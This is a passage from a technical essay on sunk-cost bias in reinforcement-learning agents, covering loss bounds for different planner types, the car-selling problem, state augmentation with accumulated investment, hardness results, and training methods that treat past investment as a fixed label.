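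A *fan graph* has more stages but a simple structure: each stage either reaches the target or leads to the next stage, much as a laboratory might try one compound after another. The best policy can fail in only one way, by failing at every stage it tries. If stage i costs c_i and succeeds with probability p_i, then F is the product of all the failure probabilities 1 − p_i times the sum of the costs. An unbiased agent would not take on those stages unless the costs added up to no more than R times the sum of the p_i. F is therefore largest when the chances of success are high enough to justify a lot of spending but low enough to leave failure likely. The worst compromise gives every stage the same small probability, and F then approaches R/e, where e is about 2.718. The loss in a fan graph is thus at most

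λR / e

At λ = 1 this bound is 0.37R instead of 0.5R, and it is the tighter of the two whenever λ is below e − 1 (about 1.72). The examples that come close to it have many stages and a λ that shrinks as the number of stages grows, so they show that the bound is nearly exact when λ is small but don't cover larger values. The paper conjectures that fan graphs are the worst case for any λ up to 1 but does not settle the question.

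### Selling a car

In the selling problem of Kawase and Nakayoshi, each step has the same cost c, and the reward varies instead. The seller, of a car for example, knows the distribution of each day's offer and can't go back to an offer she has refused. If she hasn't sold before day T, she must accept that day's offer. By day t she has paid c(t − 1) in holding costs, so her penalty for selling is λc(t − 1).

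If the seller is a present-only planner, she compares today's offer, less this penalty, with what waiting would be worth to an unbiased seller. The lowest offer she accepts is therefore too high by λc(t − 1), and this error grows every day.

To see what this can cost, take her mistakes one at a time. If she refuses an offer on day t that she should have taken, it must have beaten the value of waiting by less than λc(t − 1), or she would have sold. The refusal therefore costs her less than λc(t − 1), so long as she chooses well afterwards. Any later mistake adds its own cost. She can make one on every day but the last, so her total loss is at most

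λc · [ 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 2) ] = λc(T − 1)(T − 2) / 2

Falling offers can bring her loss arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose T = 12, c = 1 and λ = 1, and she could sell for 100 after costs on either of the first two days. The amount then falls by just under 1, then just under 2, and so on up to just under 10. Each day, the drop she faces by waiting is slightly smaller than the penalty she feels for selling at once, so she waits. She ends up with about 45, a loss of about 55.

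The loss has gone from exponential to quadratic because the daily cost is constant. Kawase and Nakayoshi note that the loss could again be exponential if the cost could rise from day to day.

An anticipating seller, who acts as if the holding cost were (1 + λ)c, maximises her profit minus λ times her holding costs. Copying the unbiased seller is one of her options, so she can't end up with less profit than the unbiased seller by more than λ times the difference between their holding costs. Those costs can differ by at most c(T − 1), which limits her loss to

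λc(T − 1)

The anticipating seller can lose nearly this much when waiting is profitable. Suppose c and λ are both 1, and the day-t offer exceeds the first day's by just under 2(t − 1). An unbiased seller waits until day 12 and gains almost 11 after costs. The anticipating seller treats each day's wait as costing 2, so she sees no gain in waiting and sells on day 1.

The losses are far smaller with more ordinary offers. Kawase and Nakayoshi compute the lowest acceptable offer on each day of the 12-day example in the previous section (c = 1, λ = 1 and offers between 0 and 8). The fixed-label planner's lowest acceptable offers are the same as an unbiased seller's.

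| Day | Present-only | Fixed-label | Anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 2.34 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 6.99 | 3.99 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 7.99 | 3.99 | 2.34 |
| 6 | 8.98 | 3.98 | 2.34 |
| 7 | 9.95 | 3.95 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 10.90 | 3.90 | 2.34 |
| 9 | 11.79 | 3.79 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 12.56 | 3.56 | 2.25 |
| 11 | 13.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected profit | 3.120 | 5.000 | 4.757 |

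From day 6 to day 11, the present-only seller holds out for more than anyone could offer. In about one run in five, she has not sold by then, so she pays 11 in holding costs and takes a last offer that averages 4. Those runs account for most of her loss of 1.88. (The thresholds in the table imply a profit of 3.126, slightly above the published 3.120.) The anticipating seller loses far less, because taking low offers at least saves her holding costs.

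Without a deadline, the present-only seller's expected profit is minus infinity, because her threshold passes 8 after the fourth day and, with probability 105/512 (about 0.21), she never sells and pays the holding cost forever. A higher holding cost would help her. If it were 4 a day, both she and an unbiased seller would take any offer on the first day, for an average profit of 4.

### A bound for any sunk-cost term

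These results depend on the details of a project or a sale. A cruder bound requires only a limit on the size of the term. Suppose b(K, a) always lies between −B and B, and the discount factor γ is included again.

Let D(π) be the expected discounted total of the terms that a policy π collects. Let π* be the best policy for the base problem and π_W the policy that maximises total reward. By definition π_W has the larger total, so

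V^(π_W) + D(π_W) ≥ V^(π*) + D(π*)

Moving terms across gives the loss in base return:

Loss(π_W) = V^(π*) − V^(π_W) ≤ D(π_W) − D(π*)

The agent gives up base return only in exchange for at least as much of the added term. No policy can collect more than B + γB + γ²B + … = B / (1 − γ), and none can collect less than −B / (1 − γ). The difference between any two policies is therefore at most twice that, and

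Loss(π_W) ≤ 2B / (1 − γ)

*The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) uses the same inequality, with an error ξ in place of B, to show that solving a problem with slightly altered rewards does little harm. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves a related result in which the loss depends on an average distance between the two reward functions instead of the largest gap.

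The limit of 2B / (1 − γ) also applies to present-only and self-predicting planners. Neither maximises total reward, but at each step the term can make one action look better than another by at most 2B, and the discounted sum of these errors is at most 2B / (1 − γ).

The bound on the loss is tighter when the form of the term is known. A continuation bonus is never negative, so D lies between 0 and B / (1 − γ), which halves the anticipating planner's maximum loss. A quit charge applies only once, so the loss from it is at most B.

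Even where it holds, the general bound can be too loose to be useful. If base rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 2 / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if B is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and B = 0.1, it still allows a loss of 20.

The bound is vacuous when K can grow without limit. If the agent spends c in every period, the continuation bonus after t periods is λct. With λ = 0.05 and c = 1, the bonus reaches 1 after 20 periods and 10 after 200, and it eventually exceeds any finite B.

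A limit on spending per period restores a finite bound, because discounting shrinks later bonuses faster than K grows. Starting from K = 0, an agent that can spend at most c per period can collect no more than

λc(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = λcγ / (1 − γ)²

and its loss can't exceed that either. With λ = 0.05, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 495, about five times what the agent with the worthless project lost in the previous section. If there is no limit on what the agent can spend in a period, even this bound disappears.

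### Which planner a trained agent resembles

An agent learns to anticipate the term if training credits each choice with all the reward that follows from it, including future values of the term. Methods that score whole episodes by total reward do this directly, and Q-learning on total reward does it one step at a time. Both push an agent towards the anticipating planner's behaviour if the agent can observe K and explores enough.

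A designer could instead train the value estimates on base reward alone and add the term only when the agent ranks its actions. The term then affects the agent's current choice but isn't counted in the value of later states. The learning rule now determines what the agent assumes about its later choices.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse a closely related situation, in which something changes the action an agent's policy chose before it is carried out. They show that Q-learning ignores the change because its update takes the maximum over the next actions. Its estimates therefore converge on the value of choosing well later, even if the agent never does. With a sunk-cost term that acts only at the moment of choice, Q-learning produces a present-only planner.

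Sarsa, another common algorithm, updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. In the version that Langlois and Everitt call empirical Sarsa, the estimates reflect future alterations but not the one affecting the current action. In the sunk-cost case, this version learns the base return of the agent's own biased behaviour, as a self-predicting planner would. The convergence proof assumes that every state and action has a separate estimate, that the agent visits all of them repeatedly, and that a consistent solution exists. Langlois and Everitt show that such a solution does not always exist.

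They tested the difference in a small grid world with a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it brought a small reward but made most later moves random. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning headed for the whisky because it valued the states beyond it as if the agent would still control its moves. Empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky, as did an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps the ones with the best results. A present-only planner makes the same mistake as the Q-learner when it starts a project assuming it will stop at the right time, although the experiment itself did not involve sunk costs.

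An agent that replans at every step can behave differently again. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that always optimise their current reward function, even though it may change later. Some ignore the change and others plan for it. If the current objective contains λK with K frozen at today's value, and the planner applies that amount to every outcome, an agent that ignores the change is a fixed-label planner. One that predicts its later selves will act on a larger K is closer to a self-predicting planner, but it evaluates their choices by today's objective instead of base return.

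A planner that doesn't foresee its own bias may learn from experience to act like one that does. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) studies agents that give too much weight to the present and at first assume they will be more patient later. Such an agent may plan to do an unpleasant task tomorrow and keep putting it off until the deadline. If it observes this and revises its strategy, then after a finite number of rounds it follows the strategy of an agent that foresaw its own behaviour from the start. The bias here is impatience, so the result doesn't carry over directly to sunk costs. But an agent trained with Sarsa gets much the same kind of feedback in every episode, because Sarsa updates its value estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value.

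## What the learner must observe and compute

Training on total reward pushes an agent towards the anticipating planner's behaviour only if the agent can observe K. Q-learning, like most reinforcement-learning methods, assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the present state and action are enough to predict the reward and the next state. The base problem has this property by construction. With a sunk-cost term, the project's state s is no longer enough, because two agents can take the same action in the same state and get different rewards if one invested more earlier.

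*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defines memorylessness, the condition under which an agent can ignore its past when it compares futures. An agent is memoryless if its preference between any two futures from a state s is the same after every path that leads to s. In the paper's example, an agent reaches a middle state by one of two routes and then chooses between two endings. If its preferred ending depends on the route, it must know which route it took before it can choose. A quit charge can create this dependence when one route requires more investment than the other, since the agent may continue after the larger investment and quit after the smaller one.

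Some sunk-cost terms pass the test. Kawase and Nakayoshi's seller pays her penalty on every outcome, so K cannot change which future she prefers.

If the reward term for past investment K breaks the Markov property, adding K to the state restores it. The agent then observes the pair (s, K), which together with the action determines the reward r(s, a) + b(K, a) and the probabilities of the next pair. The Bellman equation and the convergence guarantee for Q-learning therefore apply to these pairs as they did to the original states before the term was added.

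The technique comes from research on risk, where an agent may need to know how well it has done so far to decide how much to gamble. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total of past rewards the *stock* and update it by

stock′ = (stock + reward) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards in the same units, so the stock plus the return still to come is a rescaled version of the whole return. K needs no rescaling because the sunk-cost term depends on undiscounted spending. A neural network can learn to use the stock. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent reached different target scores depending on the stock it was given.

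*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) proves that remembering more than the state, the running total and the time does not help when a project has a deadline and the objective depends only on the probabilities of the possible final totals. For every policy that uses the full history, there is another that uses only the state, total and time and produces the same probabilities. At each combination of the three, the new policy chooses each action as often as the old one does on average across all the histories that lead there. Both policies therefore reach each combination equally often in every period up to the deadline.

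The same construction works for K. The expected value of r + b depends only on how often the agent takes each action at each combination of s, K and time, so a policy that uses those three can match the expected total of any other policy. An agent with a sunk-cost term never needs to randomise, because it maximises an ordinary expected total, whereas Lepel and Barakat's agents may have to, because their objective distorts probabilities as people do.

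### Which totals belong in the state

A quantity must be in the state if future rewards, transitions or available actions depend on it and the rest of the state doesn't reveal it. The agent must also be able to update it each period from what is already in the state and what has just happened. The right summary therefore depends on the exact form of the term:

- If the charge depends on average spending per period, the agent needs K and the number of periods, because it can't update an average without knowing how many periods went into it.
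- If the charge depends on the last three periods' spending, it needs all three amounts, so that it can drop the oldest.
- If the charge is a weighted sum of hours and dollars, it needs only the weighted sum.
- If the charge stops growing once K reaches a cap M, it needs only the smaller of K and M.

The state often already determines K. In the slot machine example, only one path leads to the second round, so K must be 3 there. Likewise, the stage determines K in the fan graph, and the day determines it in the selling problem. K adds information when paths with different costs lead to the same state.

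*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the summary from the agent's preferences instead of choosing it in advance. It merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the agent values every possible plan equally after either one, and both conditions still hold whenever the same next step is added to each. Haskell proves that this is the coarsest summary on which the agent can compute values recursively, so any other summary that works must keep at least these distinctions. Under some continuity conditions, solving a Bellman equation on the summary gives a policy as good as any that uses the full history.

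The actions open to the agent must also depend only on the summary. If two histories produce the same summary values but different bank balances, and the balance limits what the agent can do next, the state must include the balance too.

One of Haskell's examples is a stock of durable goods, which he updates by

z′ = αz + c

where c is current consumption. With α = 1 this is the update rule for K, and a smaller α makes old purchases fade. In another example, a reference stock z lowers the utility of each period by λz whatever the agent does, which is an unconditional term in the sense used earlier.

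The theorem does not cover every planner with a sunk-cost term. Haskell assumes a finite horizon and a physical state that the agent's actions don't affect, so the stage of a project would have to count as part of the memory. He also assumes that the agent agrees with its later selves about which plan is better. This holds for an anticipating planner but not for a self-predicting one, which values quitting at 0 beforehand and at −λK when the time comes. The pair (s, K) is still enough to predict the self-predicting planner's actions, but its choices no longer maximise a single value function.

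The coarsest summary that suffices for computing values can still contain more detail than the agent needs to choose actions. For the seller who incurs her penalty whatever the outcome, Haskell's method would keep K because a larger K lowers the value of all her plans, even though she could choose equally well without it.

### When the stock is hidden

Suppose that in some state the base return is −3 for continuing and 0 for quitting, but quitting also incurs a penalty of λK, with λ = 0.5. The penalty is 1 if the agent arrives with K = 2 and 5 if it arrives with K = 10. An agent that observes K quits in the first case and continues in the second.

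An agent that doesn't see K has to choose one action for both cases. If K is 10 on 60% of visits, the average charge for quitting is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4. The agent loses only 3 by continuing, so it always continues, even when it could quit for a charge of 1. If K is 10 on only 40% of visits, the average charge is 2.6 and the agent always quits.

| Visits with K = 10 | Agent | Choice | Total reward | Base return |
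|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Sees K | Continues only at K = 10 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 60% | Doesn't see K | Always continues | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 40% | Sees K | Continues only at K = 10 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| 40% | Doesn't see K | Always quits | −2.6 | 0 |

Hiding K lowers the total reward in both cases. It can't raise it, because an agent that sees K can always ignore it. Base return can move either way. Hiding K makes the over-persistence worse at 60% and happens to remove it at 40%, so a designer can't rely on hiding K to neutralise the term.

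The agent that always continues at 60% would quit without the charge, but it would also look unbiased in a test that changed K, because its choice would stay the same.

The 60% depends on what the agent did earlier. If it learns to take a route to this state that requires less investment, it will arrive with K = 10 less often. Once that share falls below one half, quitting becomes the better action here, even though the state and its rewards haven't changed. An estimate Q(s, a) that leaves out K therefore averages over a mix of histories that shifts as the policy changes, and the usual convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't cover this case.

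An agent may still recover K from other information. If every period costs the same, it can compute K from the date. A network with memory can add up the costs itself if it observes them, but it then has to learn which parts of its history matter. Ávila Pires and colleagues prefer to supply the running total because learning policies over full histories can be intractable.

### The price of a larger state

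The most obvious effect of tracking K is a larger table. With N states, a deadline of T periods and whole-number costs of at most m per period, K can take up to Tm + 1 values, so the table may need N(Tm + 1) entries for each action. For 100 states, 50 periods and costs of up to 20, that is up to 100,100 entries per action instead of 100. If the costs are in dollars and the designer tracks cents, the limit rises to about 10 million.

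Many of these entries are for pairs the agent will hardly ever visit. Suppose each of 20 steps costs an extra 1 with probability one half. The agent then incurs the full extra cost of 20 about once in a million episodes. Q-learning needs repeated visits to every pair, but the sunk-cost term is largest at the rare pairs with a large K.

The agent doesn't need separate experience for each value of K, because K doesn't affect the base rewards or the transitions. If the agent observes a move from s to s′ at a cost of 3, it has learned what that move would have done at any K. The designer knows the formula for b(K, a), so the program can use that one observation to update the estimates for K = 0, K = 1 and every other stock in the table. The computing time still grows with the number of values of K. Ávila Pires and colleagues note that the designer can also choose each episode's starting stock,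 so training can include large stocks from the first step.

A neural network avoids the table by estimating values for many stocks at once, but it has no data for stocks larger than those in its training set. In the example above, the value of the state is the larger of −0.5K and −3, so it falls by 0.5 for each extra unit of K until K reaches 6 and then stays flat. If a network is trained only on stocks below 6, the values it learns from lie on a straight line, and if it extends that line to K = 10, it predicts −5 when the true value is −3. A policy trained on the same data has the same problem, because quitting always earned more in this state and the data contain no evidence for switching at K = 6.

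The bend is typical of a quit charge. Without discounting, each extra unit of K lowers a fixed plan's expected total by λ times the probability that the plan fails, so each plan's total is a straight line when plotted against K. The agent's value at each K is the highest of these lines. As K grows, the agent switches to plans that are less likely to fail, even if they cost more. An agent trained on small stocks may never discover these plans.

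### Counting knapsacks

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* proves that computing a self-predicting planner's policy is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. No one knows a fast method for solving such problems exactly in every case.

The proof starts from a knapsack problem. Given n objects with weights w₁, …, wₙ and a knapsack that can carry a total weight of B, the problem is to count how many of the 2ⁿ possible selections of objects fit. The paper turns this problem into a project.

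1. The agent pays an entry fee C.
2. It passes through n stages. At stage i it pays w_i with probability one half and otherwise nothing. Call the total it pays in these stages X. Every selection of objects is equally likely, so the probability p that X is at most B is the number of selections that fit, divided by 2ⁿ.
3. With probability one half, the project now reaches its goal and pays R. Otherwise, one last stage remains, which costs R + λ(B + C) and is certain to reach the goal.

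In the last stage, continuing brings a net loss of λ(B + C), while quitting brings a penalty of λ(X + C). The agent therefore continues if X is greater than B and otherwise quits, so it makes the harmful mistake only when its selection of objects doesn't fit in the knapsack.

To decide whether to enter, a self-predicting planner needs its expected base return:

R/2 − ½ Σ w_i − C − ½ λ(1 − p)(B + C)

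The only unknown here is p, so anyone who could compute this return exactly could solve for p and multiply it by 2ⁿ to get the number of selections that fit.

For example, take weights of 1, 2 and 3, a capacity of 3 and λ = 1. With R = 18 and C = 1, the expected return is 4.25. Solving for p gives 5/8, which matches the five of eight selections that weigh 3 or less.

A planner might choose correctly without knowing its exact return, so the proof must also recover the number of selections that fit from the planner's choices. It sets the entry fee so that the return is exactly zero when a chosen fraction of the selections fits. The planner then enters if at least that fraction fits and declines otherwise. In the example, a fee of 4.2 corresponds to one half and a fee of 5 to three quarters. The planner enters at 4.2, where its expected return is 0.45, and declines at 5, where it would be −0.5,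 so at least four but fewer than six selections fit. Repeatedly halving the range in this way finds the exact number in about n decisions.

A present-only planner can choose its actions easily because it compares −λK with base-problem values, which don't depend on K. But the same construction shows that predicting its average return is #P-hard.

An anticipating planner faces the same difficulty if it needs its exact value. In the last stage it loses the smaller of λ(C + X) and λ(C + B), so its initial value depends on the average of min(X, B). With whole-number weights, raising B by 1 raises this average by exactly the probability that X is greater than B. Computing the planner's exact value for both B and B + 1 would therefore give the count.

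These results concern exact answers in the worst case, so they are weak evidence about whether a learning agent can do well on an ordinary project. With 60 objects whose weights are whole numbers up to 100, there are more than 10¹⁸ selections but at most 6,001 values of X, and a table of stages and stocks solves the problem quickly. The problem is hard only when the weights have many digits, so that different selections rarely have the same total. Even then, 10,000 simulated runs would usually estimate p to within one percentage point.

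An approximate stock is good enough for an anticipating planner. Suppose the planner rounds K down to a multiple of h after every step. After n steps, the rounded stock is too low by at most nh, so the planner's estimate of the quit charge is off by at most λnh. The best policy for the rounded problem therefore comes within λnh of the best possible total reward, again without discounting. With 50 steps and λ = 0.5, rounding to multiples of 0.04 reduces the total reward by at most 1.

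A small rounding error in the stock can cause a large error in a self-predicting planner's predicted base return, because that return can jump at the stock where the planner's later choice changes. In the example with three objects and an entry fee of 1, the agent quits the last stage and loses nothing more if X is 3, but continues and loses another 4 if X is 4. An error of one unit in the stock can therefore change the predicted return by 4. An agent trained with empirical Sarsa, which approximates this planner, would need accurate estimates of K near such a point to predict its own behaviour.

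## Treating past investment as a fixed label

A planner that foresees how K will grow may spend, or refuse to spend, because of the effect on the sunk-cost term. A designer can try to prevent this by treating K as a *fixed label*, a number that the agent can read but doesn't expect to change. Sometimes K really is fixed. For example, a manager who takes over a half-built factory inherits the K that her predecessor built up, and she can't change it if the term counts only the predecessor's spending. More often the agent's own spending adds to K, so the designer is making it plan on a false assumption.

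### An inherited stock

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call part of the state *exogenous* if the agent's actions don't affect how it changes. In a mobile phone network, for example, the operator can adjust the settings but not the number of customers or the weather. They prove that adding a reward that depends only on exogenous variables doesn't change the best policy.

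For an inherited stock, the theorem needs two conditions:

- The action does not affect K, so P(s′, K′ | s, K, a) = P(K′ | K) · P(s′ | s, a).
- The term does not depend on the action. The agent receives r(s, a) + g(K), and g(K) is the same whatever it does.

(The original theorem also lets the exogenous variable influence the rest of the state and the base reward. A sunk cost by definition does neither.)

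Let V_h(s) be the best base value with h steps left, and let G_h(K) be the expected discounted sum of g(K) over those steps. The claim is that the best total value splits in two:

W_h(s, K) = V_h(s) + G_h(K)

With one step left, the agent gets g(K) plus the largest r(s, a), so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds with h − 1 steps left. The Bellman equation for h steps is then

W_h(s, K) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + g(K) + γ E V_{h−1}(s′) + γ E G_{h−1}(K′) ]

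The first condition makes γ E G_{h−1}(K′) the same for every action, and the second makes g(K) the same for every action. Both terms can therefore move outside the maximum, where they add up to G_h(K). Only the base problem remains inside, so the claim holds for h steps, and any policy that is best for the base problem is also best for the total reward.

Payments that stop when the agent quits fail the second condition, because they amount to a continuation bonus.

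A quit charge fails it too, even when the agent can't change the stock. Suppose a project has an inherited K of 10 and needs one last attempt, which costs 6 and has a 50% chance of winning a prize of 10. The attempt is worth −1, so the new manager should quit. But if every unfinished ending carries a charge of λK, with λ = 0.5, quitting is worth −5 and trying is worth −6 + 5 − 2.5 = −3.5, so she tries. Without discounting, this charge affects her choices in the same way as raising the prize by λK. Inheriting the stock only prevents her own spending from changing the charge.

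An exogenous reward term that doesn't change the best policy can still slow down learning. This was the main concern of Dietterich and colleagues, who calculate how many runs are enough to estimate a policy's value to a given accuracy. Suppose the base return has a standard deviation of 5, and other departments' spending adds an independent term with a standard deviation of 25. By their formula, 500 runs are enough to estimate the value to within 1 with 95% probability from the base return alone, compared with 13,000 from the total return. Removing the exogenous reward lowers this number unless that reward tends to offset variation in the rest of the return.

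When the agent's own actions add to K, the first condition fails. K′ is K + c(s) if the agent continues and K if it quits, so K′ depends on the action. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such a state fully endogenous, because the current state and action can affect every part of the next state.

If 1,000 agents add to one shared total, a single agent's spending will hardly show up in the data, and K will look exogenous. Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, warn that certifying a variable as exogenous can take an impractical amount of data when the action's effect on it is small. But with a continuation bonus on the shared total, a wasted unit still raises K by one unit and earns the agent λγ/(1 − γ), however much the others have spent. The designer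 should therefore determine whether K is exogenous from the rule that updates it, not from a statistical test.

### When the label cancels

Now suppose the agent can add to K but plans as if K will stay at today's value. This fixed-label planner makes exactly the same choices as an unbiased one if every way of ending the project, including completion, carries the charge λK, the project is sure to end by some deadline, and there is no discounting.

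At the deadline, the planner values the project at q(s) − λK. Suppose it values each of the next period's states at V(s′) − λK, with the same K. Then it values today's state at

max { q(s) − λK, b(s) − c(s) + E V(s′) − λK } = max { q(s), b(s) − c(s) + E V(s′) } − λK

Subtracting λK from both options doesn't change which is larger, and the larger value becomes V(s) − λK, so the same step can be repeated backward to the present. The planner will use a larger K tomorrow, but the proof holds for that K too. The planner therefore makes the same choices as the unbiased agent every day and gets the same base return.

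Kawase and Nakayoshi prove this for their seller, who bears the penalty whenever she sells. On day 6 of their 12-day example she has paid 5 in holding costs, so with λ = 1 she values an offer of 4.5 at −0.5. An unbiased seller would value waiting at 3.975 and accept the offer. The fixed-label seller expects to carry today's penalty of 5 into any later sale, so she values waiting at −1.025 and also accepts, as she should.

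The charge on selling today gives the seller a reason to wait worth λK, and the same charge on a later sale gives her an equal reason not to wait. A seller who anticipates the later charge has a further reason not to wait, because each day adds λc to it. Treating past investment as a fixed label removes this further reason, which is the part of the anticipation distortion that comes from her own additions to K.

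Planning as if one's bias won't change can be harmful in other settings. Kawase and Nakayoshi note that it causes large losses when the bias is impatience, and they attribute their result to the way the sunk-cost penalty cancels in this model.

### When it doesn't

The cancellation fails if continuing gives the planner a way to avoid part of the charge. Suppose that a plan ends after τ periods, and let x be 1 if that ending carries the charge and 0 if it doesn't. Compared with quitting now, a fixed-label planner values the plan too highly by

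λK · (1 − E[γ^τ x])

This is zero if there is no discounting and the plan is sure to end with a charge. It is positive if there is discounting or if completing the plan avoids the charge.

If every unfinished ending carries a charge and there is no discounting, the excess is λK times the plan's chance of completion. In the slot machine, K is 3 after a loss, and a second round is worth −2/3 before the charge and wins one time in three. The excess is therefore λ × 3 × 1/3 = λ, so the player goes on only if λ is more than 2/3. With the charge included, when λ = 1/3, quitting is worth −1 and playing is worth −2/3 − 2/3 × 1 = −4/3, so the player quits. When λ = 1, quitting is worth −3 and playing is worth −8/3, so the player goes on.

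At λ = 1/3 the label works better than any of the biased planners did in this example. The player starts because K is zero, stops after a loss, and earns the full 1/3. At λ = 1 the player earns −1/9, which is 4/9 less than the full 1/3. This is worse than the result for an anticipating planner, who never starts and so earns only 1/3 less.

A longer project can cost a fixed-label planner much more. Suppose the prize is 10, each attempt succeeds one time in ten, the first attempt costs 1, and every attempt costs 10% more than the last. Let λ be 1. The planner acts as if the prize were 10 + K, so it values a one-in-ten chance at 1 + K/10. After one failure K is 1 and the next attempt costs 1.10. After two, K is 2.10 and the next costs 1.21. The price always equals what the planner thinks the chance is worth, so if it breaks ties in favour of continuing, it tries again every time. (If each attempt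 were slightly cheaper, it wouldn't need the tie.)

An unbiased agent breaks even on the first attempt and then stops. With 20 attempts available, the fixed-label planner loses 9.4 on average. With no limit, it eventually wins the prize of 10 but spends 100 on average, for a loss of 90. An anticipating planner can't lose more than half the prize at λ = 1, and here it loses nothing because the prospect of future charges keeps it from starting. The fixed-label planner lacks this protection because it ignores future charges.

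Discounting leaves a bias even if the charge also applies on completion. Delaying exit by one period reduces the present value of the charge from λK to γλK, a gain of λK(1 − γ). In the earlier example of the dead project, K = 100, λ = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and keeping the project going costs 3 per period. Delaying by one period saves 5 and costs 3, so the planner delays. In the next period K is 103, and the saving is slightly larger. The planner would quit only if K were below 60.

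A designer can fix this by adding interest to a delayed charge, so that a charge of 50 today becomes 55.56 next period and has the same present value whenever the agent incurs it. The project must still have a deadline, or the agent can avoid the charge by never quitting.

A continuation bonus doesn't cancel under any discount factor, because a fixed-label planner subtracts λK from the cost of each further period. Treating K as fixed does stop the planner from spending to earn a larger bonus. Suppose λ = 0.05, γ = 0.99, and a worthless project costs 1 per period. Starting from K = 0, a fixed-label planner calculates a future bonus of zero and rejects the project, while an anticipating planner takes it on. But if K is already above 20, the bonus exceeds 1 and the fixed-label planner never stops.

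| Sunk-cost term | Bias towards continuing that remains under a fixed label |
|---|---|
| Charge on every exit, no discounting | None |
| Charge on every exit, discounting | λK(1 − γ) for a one-period delay |
| Charge on every unfinished ending, no discounting | λK times the chance of completion |
| Continuation bonus | λK for each further period |
| Payment of λK every period, before and after quitting | None |

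The first row assumes that the project is sure to end. The last row doesn't need this assumption because the payment meets both conditions of the exogenous-reward theorem once the planner holds K fixed.

### Imposing the label in training

An agent trained on total reward learns how K grows, so it won't adopt the label by itself. The most direct remedy is to freeze K at each decision. In Q-learning, the designer adds the label k as an input and keeps it the same on both sides of the update:

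Q(s, a; k) ← Q(s, a; k) + α [ r + b(k, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′; k) − Q(s, a; k) ]

Ordinary training on total reward would use K′ in the estimate for the next state. With k fixed, each label defines a separate, ordinary decision problem, and the usual convergence guarantee applies to each. To act, the agent looks up the estimates for k equal to its current K.

Freezing K can give different results under different algorithms. Many methods score an action by the rewards that followed it, and a designer can recompute that score with K frozen at its value when the action was taken. But the policy chose the later actions using later values of K. In the slot machine with λ = 1, the frozen charge at the first round is zero, so the score is the base return. If the policy plays on after a loss, that return is −1/9, and the agent learns not to start, as a self-predicting planner would. Q-learning with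 a frozen k uses the value of the best next action for k = 0, which is to stop after a loss. It therefore values the first round at 1/3 and starts, as a fixed-label planner would.

A designer can also limit the term's influence on earlier actions. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that optimises each action for one step only, using the immediate reward and an approval score meant to supply foresight. It proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. With a sunk-cost term, the agent therefore has no reason to raise K now to earn a bonus later.

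One-step credit for the whole reward is too short-sighted for most projects, unless the approval score makes up for it. The firm with the two-period product would never start, because it spends 3 in its first period and earns nothing until later. A narrower rule gives the base reward its usual long-term credit and cuts off only the sunk-cost term after one step. But this drops the charges on later exits, which had cancelled today's charge. With Q-learning, the result is the present-only planner again.

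Blocking gradients through K usually isn't enough to make past investment a fixed label. Neural networks learn by computing how a small change in each internal number would affect a score, and most software can block a gradient by treating a chosen number as a constant in that calculation. But the common learning methods don't use that derivative to learn how K affects the return. A policy-gradient method, for instance, makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. If wasting a unit adds more to the continuation bonus than it subtracts from the rest of the return, the recorded return rises. Blocking the gradient doesn't remove that gain, so training still makes waste more likely.

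The command can help if the training method computes policy updates by differentiating through a model of the project in which K is an explicit variable. Even then, any value estimate learned from actual returns may bring the effect back. The designer can impose the label reliably only by changing the value of K that goes into the return.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the state into a robust part and a *delicate* part, such as a user's political beliefs, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. The agent should maximise only those effects of its actions on reward that do not pass through the delicate part.

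The method starts from a causal diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows into the delicate state from the agent's actions and the robust state in the current and later periods. They prove that this removes any incentive to control the delicate state. They also prove that the new objective equals, up to a constant, the ordinary return calculated with the delicate state that would have followed from a default action instead of the one the agent's action brings about.

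They suggest three ways to fill in that value:

- simulate a trusted default policy and record what happens to the delicate state
- use a rule for how the delicate state normally develops
- keep the delicate state at its current value

The value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back. If K is the delicate state, keeping its current value gives the fixed label.

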